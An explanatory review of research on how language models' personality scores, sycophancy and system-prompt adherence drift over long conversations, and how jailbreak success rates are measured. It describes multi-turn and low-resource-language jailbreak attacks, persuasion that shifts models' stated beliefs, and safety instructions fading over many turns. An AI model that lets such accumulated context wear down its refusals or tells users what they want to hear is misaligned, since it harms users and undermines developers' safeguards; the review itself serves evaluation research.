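# How language models' measured traits change during long conversations, and whether this makes them easier to jailbreak

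## Traits, turns and jailbreaks: what is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, a user and a model exchange messages in conversations that can run from a few messages to thousands. Developers usually train these models to act as a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. Many tests of this behavior cover only the first reply. More recently, researchers have also measured later replies, and in a number of settings the model's personality scores, tone or readiness to refuse had changed by then. Other researchers study jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful help despite its training to refuse. Some of these attacks are spread over many messages. Changes in a model's manner might also weaken its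 refusals, but whether the experiments support this depends on what each one measured.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A trait is a tendency in the replies that is scored with a stated instrument, such as agreeableness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or willingness to refuse. A persona is the character that the replies express, whether it comes from training or a prompt. Drift is a change in a trait's score between an earlier and a later point in a conversation, whether gradual or sudden. None of these terms implies an inner self. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long programming sessions, defines persona drift as a change in observable response style relative to matched reference contexts, and does not assume that any hidden "persona state" has changed.

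### Why the thirtieth reply can differ from the first

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout a conversation. The input does not. Before each reply the model typically processes its whole context: the system prompt (instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation), the user's messages so far, and its own earlier replies. In symbols, the reply at turn $t$ is a sample

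$$r_t \sim p_\theta(\text{reply} \mid c_t), \qquad c_t = (s, u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, \ldots, u_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, and $u_i$ and $r_i$ for the user's messages and the model's replies. At turn 1 the context holds the system prompt and one message. At turn 30 it holds thirty messages from the user and twenty-nine replies that the model itself produced. The function is the same, but its argument is different, so the probabilities of the possible replies can be different as well.

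Each reply a model gives becomes part of its input at every later turn, including an odd reply at turn 3 that it might have produced only once in fifty samples. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that reasoning errors, false statements and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next in real conversations. The history matters more at some turns than others, since the paper also found that 36.4% of user turns were self-contained and that cutting earlier replies down to one-sentence summaries often left quality intact.

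Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the loop using finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final reply. Over 2,973 conversations the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many individual outcomes changed. On tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The shorter context does not explain the effect, because in a subset of 264 conversations the gain was 0.069 with one-word replacements and 0.068 with filler as long as the original replies. These scores measure task success, not traits, but they show that a model's earlier words can alter its later ones.

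A single-turn test puts each question $q$ to the model in a fresh conversation, sampling from $p_\theta(\text{reply} \mid s, q)$ with no earlier turns. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in such a test, that is a good estimate of its refusal rate at turn 1, but it can't be used as an estimate for turn 30. A multi-turn test scores replies that follow earlier turns, but a real user might have written a different message at turn 4 if the model had answered differently at turn 3. Li and colleagues replay recorded messages, which keeps the user's side constant but leaves out any such adaptation.

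### Four kinds of instrument

In questionnaires, a method taken from research on human personality, the model rates statements about itself on a numbered scale, and the ratings add up to a trait score. These self-descriptions may not match how the model behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements written for language models, on habits such as over-refusal and unrequested elaboration, and gave each statement to every model 30 times. The scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar mismatch between models' agreement with general statements and their advice in scenarios built from those statements. The conversation itself may contribute to the mismatch, so *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation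 of LLMs* (2026) varies whether the questionnaire and the behavioural task take place in the same conversation or separate ones.

An LLM judge is a second language model that scores replies against a written rubric. It can assess meaning, but two judges may grade the same reply differently. When Ding and colleagues compared judges on their four-point scale, the scores correlated at 0.75, but agreement beyond chance was a moderate 0.42 (1 would be perfect). Judges can also differ from human raters in the model's favor. In the 25-model questionnaire study, self-reported responsiveness, one of the traits measured, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies.

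Fixed text features are things a short program can count, such as length, line breaks and hedging phrases like "as an AI". The count is the same on every run, but it captures only wording and can miss the wording's function. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) identified refusals and sycophancy by recurring phrases, and false answers by string matching. They then checked 900 replies by hand and found that the program had misclassified 6.5% of them.

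The last kind of instrument measures the model's internal activations. An activation is a long vector of numbers $h$ that the model computes at each layer for each token. Given a direction $v$ of length one, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle = \sum_i h_i v_i$ measures how far the activation extends along it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. A single projection like this can be the same for very different characters. For example, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produces more harmful answers.

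### Drift and its look-alikes

A score may be lower at turn 30 than at turn 1 without any drift, because replies are sampled and scores vary between runs even when the context is identical. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces this variation but does not remove it. Li and colleagues ran 60 of their interventions three times each at temperature zero, and for 17 of them the outcome (better, worse or unchanged) differed between runs.

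Counting turns as if they were separate experiments makes the noise look smaller than it is. Neighbouring turns resemble each other, so 200 turns from one conversation carry much less information than 200 conversations. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applies a correction from climate science,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a turn's score and the score of the turn before. With $n = 200$ and $\rho = 0.8$ the effective number of observations is about 22, and a correlation of 0.15 that had looked significant ($p = 0.034$) no longer does ($p = 0.51$). In Schessl's own data 81 associations passed the usual test and 47 survived correction. Those data come from five German-speaking users, so the 42% loss need not hold elsewhere, but the formula applies wherever a study pools turns.

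A change of topic is harder to rule out, because a reply to someone in grief ought to sound different from a reply about a broken spreadsheet. Lu and colleagues found that the text of the latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell along their axis, but for only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. A reply's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the message it answers, although the earlier conversation shapes that message.

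Simhi and colleagues partly separated the effect of a model's previous response from the effect of the question's topic. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, a gap of 57 points. But the conversations placed similar questions next to each other, so a question likely to draw a refusal tended to follow another such question. When the researchers held the question fixed and varied only whether the model had just refused or answered, the gap was 17 points. On a second set, Do-Not-Answer, the gap was 59 points in the original test and 5 with the question fixed. The fixed-question test used one model and only questions that had drawn both refusals and answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the similarity of neighbouring questions probably explains a good part of the original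 gap.

A loss of task accuracy can also look like a change in character. For example, a model that fails to notice a user's mistake will look agreeable. All five models that Li and colleagues tested did worse when a task arrived in pieces over several turns than when it arrived whole. The drop ranged from 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on the 0-to-1 scale. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates the loss of accuracy in long tasks into the part caused by length and the part caused by the model's own mistakes in the context. The researchers replaced the history with an error-free one and attributed any remaining decline to length. They then added errors and attributed any further decline to the model's own mistakes. Qwen3 models with step-by-step "thinking" switched on no longer showed the decline from their own mistakes.

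An invented example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose an LLM judge scores candour, meaning willingness to contradict a user who is wrong, from 0 to 10. In 40 conversations, the users start with spreadsheet formulas and end with their business plans, and every scored message contains a false claim. Mean candour falls from 8.0 at turn 1 to 7.2 at turn 5 and 5.5 at turn 10. The researcher then adds two control conversations, shown in the last two rows.

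| What precedes the scored message | Scored message | Mean candour (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Turn 1, about a formula | 8.0 |
| The nine real turns | Turn 10, about a business plan | 5.5 |
| Nothing | The same turn-10 message | 6.5 |
| Nine neutral turns of equal length | The same turn-10 message | 6.3 |

The message accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points lost, because the model is gentler about business plans than about formulas even in a fresh conversation. The remaining 1.0 is the drift, the difference the preceding turns make to the score for the same message. Neutral text of equal length produces 0.2 of it, which leaves 0.8 for the content of the nine turns. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two means of 40 has a standard error of about 0.27, so 0.8 is unlikely to be chance. With five conversations in each row, the standard error would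 be 0.76 and the researcher could not rule out chance. The researcher can also check accuracy by asking the model outright, after the nine real turns, whether the claim is true. If it spots the falsehood less often than in a fresh conversation, it may be scoring lower on candour because it has become worse at recognising the error.

Published studies use different controls. Ding and colleagues use meaningless filler matched in length and turn structure, but this does not control for topic. Ko and Geiping (2026) study debates between models in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They subtract the average for each topic, compare every pairing with debates between a model and a copy of itself, and repeat selected runs with neutral roles and with three random seeds.

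### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, or ASR. Take $n$ harmful requests $q_i$, allow up to $K$ tries at each, and let a judge $J$ mark a reply $y$ with 1 if it counts as harmful help and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{ik}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } k \le K\,\big].$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal reached once in a hundred tries counts as much as one reached in all hundred.

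The number of tries therefore matters a great deal. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 1% after one try, about 10% after ten, 60% after 90 and 98% after 392, with no improvement in the attack. The figure of 392 tries comes from a paper re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, which reported 89% for one method and 31% for a rival on the same model. They found that the higher-scoring method had drawn 392 replies per request, while the rival had drawn only one.

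The formula holds only if tries are independent and $p$ is constant, but $p$ varies between real requests. Suppose half of them have $p = 0.02$ and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 0.01, but the chance of at least one success in 90 tries falls from 60% to 42%, and it can't exceed 50% however many tries are made. Tries within one conversation are also not independent, because the model processes its earlier refusals and the attacker can adjust to them. Measured curves are therefore better than computed ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B, an older and small model, on 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. An LLM judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%.

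The choice of judge can change the measured success rate just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when a program counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an LLM judged the replies. Of the 50 replies selected for review from one of the three models, 31 only translated the request back into English. Even a fairly accurate judge distorts comparisons if its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between systems. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half of the time on each of two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

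A ten-turn attack gives the model up to ten chances to produce something harmful, so the fair comparison is with ten single-turn attempts, rather than one, each in a new conversation and scored by the same judge.

### Three separate claims

Three claims each need their own evidence: that traits drift during conversations, that a shifted persona weakens refusals, and that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn ones.

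Trait drift, a shifted persona and a successful multi-turn attack do not imply one another. Traits may drift towards caution, so that a model refuses more at turn 30 than at turn 1. A persona can be far from the default without any drift, as when Lu and colleagues assigned a role through the system prompt and asked a harmful question at the second turn. That test measures refusals under a shifted persona, but not whether ordinary conversations produce the shift. A multi-turn attack can also succeed with the persona unchanged, because the attacker had more tries or broke the request into parts that look harmless individually. To show that drift makes long conversations dangerous, an experiment would have to prevent the drift, keep the attacker's messages the same, and find that fewer attacks succeed.

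## Questionnaires answered with and without earlier conversation

One way to look for drift is to have a model fill in the same personality questionnaire twice, once in a fresh conversation and once after other text, and compare the scores. Most researchers use the Big Five, a scheme from human psychology with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model gets a statement about itself and picks one of five options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". For a statement that expresses the trait, "very accurate" earns 5 points and "very inaccurate" earns 1. For a statement that expresses the opposite, the points run the other way. A model that picks "moderately accurate" for both "Love to daydream" and "Do not like poetry" therefore gets 4 points towards openness from one and 2 from the other. The score for trait $d$ is the average over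 its $N_d$ statements,

$$S_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} s_i .$$

The Short Dark Triad works the same way, with 27 statements on Machiavellianism (manipulation and cynicism), narcissism and psychopathy (callousness and impulsivity). Researchers also write Big Five traits into system prompts to vary a model's state before attempting a jailbreak.

### Earlier answers as context

Researchers usually give the model each questionnaire statement in a fresh conversation. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared this with keeping all the earlier statements and answers in the context. Its questionnaire has 120 statements, so in the second version the model responds to the last one with its 119 earlier answers in context. The seven models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Haiku and Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion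 parameters.

The researchers wanted to know how steady the answers were when they changed something that should not matter. They varied five things, one at a time: the temperature, the wording of the options, the order of the options, the instruction, and the wording of the statements. Each had three variants, which gave three runs to compare. Write $s_{i,k}$ for the score of statement $k$ in run $i$, and $m$ for the number of statements. Two of the measures are simple:

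$$\text{TAR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[s_{1,k}=s_{2,k}=s_{3,k}], \qquad \text{ED} = \frac{1}{3m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i<j}|s_{i,k}-s_{j,k}| .$$

The total agreement rate (TAR) is the share of statements that get the same score in all three runs. ED is the average distance between the scores from two runs. A statement scored 4, 4 and 5 counts as a disagreement for TAR and adds 0.67 to the sum that is averaged to get ED.

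Sandhan and colleagues added a measure of their own, trajectory consistency (TC), which compares the pattern of scores over the whole questionnaire. They smooth each run with a moving average over four statements, rescale it to mean zero and standard deviation one, and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical curve with a band of uncertainty around it. At each point $x$ along the questionnaire they then divide the width that all three bands share, $W_{\text{int}}$, by the total width that the bands cover, $W_{\text{union}}$:

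$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{x_m}\int_0^{x_m}\frac{W_{\text{int}}(x)}{W_{\text{union}}(x)}\,dx .$$

Their last measure, OCEAN consistency, applies the same calculation to the five trait scores, arranged in all 120 possible orders so that the result doesn't depend on any one order. Because of the rescaling, TC compares only the shape of the scores, so it would still be perfect if every score in one run were a point higher than in the others.

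Conversation history mostly made the answers steadier. Across seven models and five kinds of variation, the agreement rate (TAR) rose in 26 of 35 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. With reordered options, GPT-4-Turbo's TAR rose from 45.0% without history to 90.8% with it. With reworded options, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 11.7% to 70.0%. But GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 52.5% to 32.5% with a changed instruction, and the smallest Llama model's fell on three of the five variations. TAR and TC also did not always change in the same direction. For Claude-3.5-Haiku, TAR rose on four variations while TC fell on four.

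The gain probably occurs because the models imitate their earlier answers. When the researchers kept only the last few answers in GPT-3.5-Turbo's context, its scores moved closer to the full-history scores as they kept more answers. They also falsified the history so that every earlier answer was (C), "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models had picked (C) for only two or three of the 120 statements. With the false history, the two GPT models picked it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and the smallest Llama picked it every time.

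Steadier answers are not necessarily more coherent. The models tended to give matching answers to pairs of similar statements, but often failed to give opposite answers to opposing statements such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say".

The steadier answers that models gave with history also differed from their answers in fresh conversations. Among the four models whose shifts Sandhan and colleagues compared, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores for individual statements moved most between the versions with and without history, followed by GPT-4-Turbo's. The Big Five profiles of these two models also changed most, and their agreement rates rose sharply on several variations. A model can become more consistent and still drift, because consistency describes the spread of scores under one condition, while drift describes the distance between two conditions. In an invented example, a model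 scores 3.4, 3.9 and 4.4 on agreeableness in three fresh runs, and 4.7, 4.8 and 4.8 with history. The range shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, while the mean moves from 3.9 to about 4.8. Testing this model only with history would make it look very stable and would miss the change in its mean score.

It is unclear which of the two profiles better represents a model. Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters and compared the models' scores with human ratings of the characters. Including the conversation history improved the match, but for GPT-3.5-Turbo the increase was only from 67.9 to 68.7, on a measure where random answers score 67.4. This is weak evidence for preferring either profile.

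### Size, reasoning and the order of questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, ran a much larger test called PERSIST, with more than two million answers. They count 25 open models, but their full list has 29 entries, including two closed Claude models that they used only to study reasoning. They gave each model the 44-statement Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. They varied the question order (250 random orders), the wording (100 paraphrases), the assigned persona, whether the model reasoned step by step, and whether earlier questions and answers stayed in the context.

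Shuffling the questions tests whether the earlier conversation affects a model's answers. If a model sees each question alone, the order can't affect its answers, so any effect of order must come from the conversation so far. Reordering alone could produce large shifts in the measured traits. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, the answers to a question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

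Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability, though 0.3 is a smaller variation than it may sound. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The figure is also an average over questions, so a few questions with widely varying answers could account for most of it. The instability does not seem to come from wording the questions for humans. When the researchers rewrote items for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much.

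Larger models' scores varied less. Their answers were also more socially desirable, with higher agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower scores on all three dark traits. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may be connected to the lower variation, because scores near the end of a scale have less room to move.

Reasoning made the answers more variable in GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. The GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also assigned higher probabilities to the answers they gave. The researchers attribute this to a model writing a different justification on each run and then answering in line with it. Sandhan and colleagues saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they left out of their main results. Its agreement rate across runs fell from 64.2% without history to 14.2% with it. Most current frontier models reason before they answer, so CAPE's main finding,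 that history makes answers more consistent, may not apply to them.

In PERSIST, keeping the earlier conversation made answers more variable for the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable for the four larger ones. Tosato and colleagues report $p<0.001$ for both groups, but with only four models, the test they used (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) can't give a two-sided $p$ below 0.125, even if all four change in the same direction. The reported value for the larger group must therefore come from counting smaller units, presumably individual questions, as separate observations. The correlation between size and the effect of history across all 23 models is better evidence that the effect depends on size ($\rho=-0.51$, $p=0.013$). It also fits CAPE, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama benefited less from history than the 70-billion-parameter one.

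### Beliefs before and after debate and reading

In both of these studies, the earlier conversation consists of the questionnaire itself. A conversation about something else is closer to ordinary use. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play characters and answer a questionnaire on personal values after simulated conversations on different topics. It then compared how the characters ranked against each other each time. In every model tested, the rankings were less stable than those of human respondents.

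Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. They define a "belief" as an observable response, which can be a choice between two statements, a rating from 0 to 100, or an action that implies a position. In one set of tasks, two models debated, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests, chosen because the models disagreed about them. In the other set, a model read a political text of up to 80,000 words or did research on the web, and the researchers asked about 51 political issues such as gun control.

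The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's position changed. The first number in each cell is for stated beliefs and the second is for actions. The persuasion column covers arguments from facts, one of five techniques the researchers tried.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
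| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Some of these figures don't match the paper's detailed results. For example, Grok 4's fourteen per-text figures for actions after reading average 32.5% rather than 23.3%.

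GPT-5 changed its stated position in more than half of the debates. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the borderline requests, and Geng and colleagues note that this made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes were therefore probably towards refusal, so the high rate of change does not mean that it became less safe.

The models' stated beliefs usually moved towards the politics of the text they had read. Grok 4 changed its position on 51% of the issues after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* and on 15.7% after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The models mostly started out leaning progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. A text's general slant may matter more than its facts. On a subset of ten issues, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, and at least 83%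 of the time when the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each issue.

Some of these changes may occur because the model was asked twice, not because it drifted. The statistical tests for reading compare the share of changed answers with zero, but a share can't be negative, so random switching alone would push it above zero. The research column provides a partial check. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political positions there, so chance can't explain much of the 13.5% it changed after reading. The moral dilemmas have no such check, and answers to contested questions may well be easier to change.

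The actions are harder to interpret. In one task the model worked at a border checkpoint, and when it turned away an applicant with missing documents, a judge model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though the model could equally have been following the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed in 23% to 33% of cases after each of the fourteen texts, conservative or progressive, which looks a lot like variation between runs. Grok 4's actions did depend on the text, changing in 59% to 70% of cases after four of the conservative texts and in 10% to 23% after the progressive ones.

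Models' actions sometimes changed along with their stated beliefs, but not reliably. In debates, GPT-5 changed what it said more often than what it did, and Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. With longer persuasion, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. Even similar percentages would not show that beliefs and actions changed together, because they could have changed on different questions.

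### Do the scores predict behaviour?

If questionnaire scores are a poor guide to what a model does, the score changes described above may be a poor guide too. Big Five scores have a long record of predicting outcomes such as divorce and occupational success in people, but no such record exists for models. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites work in which models' answers to human scales such as HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, often don't group into the expected traits.

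In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behavior. They gave twelve models the questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable clearly changed their self-rated agreeableness but mostly had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

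*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, described earlier, tested whether the problem with questionnaires is that they ask models about human traits. Its most relevant result here is for guardedness, which covers caution and refusal. Human raters agreed well on which models were guarded, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' own. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The self-ratings were highly repeatable, so a questionnaire can give consistent results without measuring the intended trait.

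These comparisons are between models, whereas drift is a change in one model over time. A questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect drift, but in *Stable Personas* (2026) the questionnaire missed a change that observers recorded. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of models playing strongly marked personas rose by 0.20 points on average, while observers' ratings of those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

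The best reply to the objection is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, written by some of the researchers who raised it. It argues that the Big Five is too general, since even in people a broad trait seldom correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. The researchers instead asked about the behaviour itself, so that a model rated how carefully it intended to play a particular card game rather than how cautious it was in general. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The average was 0.40, which is in the range found in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Models differed widely. Across all the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning that Sonnet's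 behaviour tended to go against its answers.

The researchers themselves tested a weakness in this reply. When the questions and the task share a conversation, the model's answers are still in the context when the task begins, and they may shape the behaviour they seem to predict. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour collapsed for sycophancy. It held up better for honesty and implicit bias, where behaviour depends less on the immediate prompt. Sycophancy is also the behaviour one would most expect to drift, since it responds so strongly to what the user has just said.

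A changed Big Five score is good evidence that a model's description of itself depends on the conversation, but weak evidence that anything else has changed. Specific questions give better evidence of drift, though asking them during a conversation can alter the turns that follow. A researcher can avoid this by asking them in a copy of the conversation and continuing the original without them.

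## Assigned personas over eight to a hundred turns

An assigned persona gives researchers a target to compare a model's behavior with, which a personality questionnaire does not. If the system prompt tells a model to be sarcastic, they can check at any turn whether its replies still are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of the same chatbot separate system prompts and had them talk to each other, with one playing the user and the other being tested. Some of their 100 prompts assigned a character. Others set a rule about format or language, such as "Always reply in French", or gave the model facts to remember, so the "instruction drift" they measured is broader than a change of persona.

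Every prompt came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the probe was a question about what to do in London, and the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. To keep the probes from affecting the conversation, the researchers first let the two copies talk for eight rounds, each a message and a reply. Then, for each round, they replaced the user's message with the probe and had the tested copy answer it with the earlier conversation in its context.

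In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, Llama 2-70B followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The tested Llama copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues warn that safety rules in a system prompt could fade in the same way and leave the model easier to jailbreak, but they did not test this.

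### The attention-decay explanation

Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. A model has many attention heads working in parallel. At step $t$, each head gives every token $i$ in the context a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the weights add up to 1, so the tokens compete for them. If the system prompt takes up the first $|s|$ tokens, its share of a head's attention is

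$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i} .$$

As a conversation gets longer, each attention head divides its attention among more tokens. If a head divided it evenly, a 40-token prompt would get 10% after 400 tokens and 1% after 4,000, and its share would shrink with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues tracked one head of the smaller Llama 2-7B through 12 conversations and found a different pattern. The prompt's share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next reply, after the partner's message had entered the context.

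They offer a geometric explanation, worked out for a simplified model. The vectors for the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone within a space of thousands of dimensions. Tokens that the model generates stay close to that cone, but the partner's tokens can point outside it and widen it, so that the prompt's vectors cover a smaller share of it. They prove that roughly $4D$ random tokens, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, are enough to make the cone fill the entire space. For Llama 2-70B, with $D = 8{,}192$, that is more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times as many as the model can read at once, and real messages are not random. A second result covers partial widening. The argument makes the drop between replies plausible but does not predict its size.

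Li and colleagues acknowledge that they saw attention and adherence fall together, which does not establish that one caused the other. They went on to try a remedy, split-softmax, which rescales the weights:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

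with $k$ between 0 and 1. The prompt's share rises from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, and the weights still add up to 1. With a share of 4% and $k = 0.5$, for example, the new share is 20%. Each token of the prompt then counts five times as much as before, and every other token loses a sixth of its weight.

The researchers compared split-softmax with two alternatives: repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three can damage a model's general ability, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by the same amount. Split-softmax generally kept adherence at least as high as the alternatives did, but repeating the prompt worked better in the later rounds. Classifier-free guidance helped mainly in the first round.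 These runs used only five of the 100 prompts. The success of split-softmax is also weak evidence about what causes drift, because giving the prompt more weight should make a model follow it more closely whatever the cause.

Later research has confirmed the decline more firmly than its cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites Robinette and colleagues, who found that several model architectures followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. It also cites Patel and colleagues, who argue that attention cannot strengthen its focus on a task as competing text builds up. But Dongre and colleagues found that models' divergence from their goals levels off, which would be unexpected if the cause were a steadily shrinking share of attention.

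### Sarcastic and cold personas over 100 turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, followed assigned personas for much longer. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 scripts, each with 100 messages from one imaginary user in a conversation about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They then sent every script to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added system prompt, with a sarcastic persona and with a cold one. The sarcastic prompt called for mocking the user while still giving sound advice, and the cold prompt called for an emotionless, machine-like manner. An LLM judge scored the resulting 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and anthropomorphism (how humanlike the reply seemed).

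Because the user's messages were the same in every condition, each reply in persona has a counterpart, the reply that the same model gave to the same message without a persona. Reani and colleagues measured the distance between the two scores,

$$D = |Y_{\text{persona}} - Y_{\text{default}}| ,$$

and averaged it over the three hostility scales for the sarcastic persona and the two warmth scales for the cold one. They then fitted a straight line to $D$ over the 100 turns. The last column below gives the change along that line from turn 1 to turn 100. It is larger than the difference between the early and late averages because each average covers many turns.

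| Model | Persona | Distance from default, early turns | Late turns | Change over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | −2.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | −2.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | −1.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | −0.69 |

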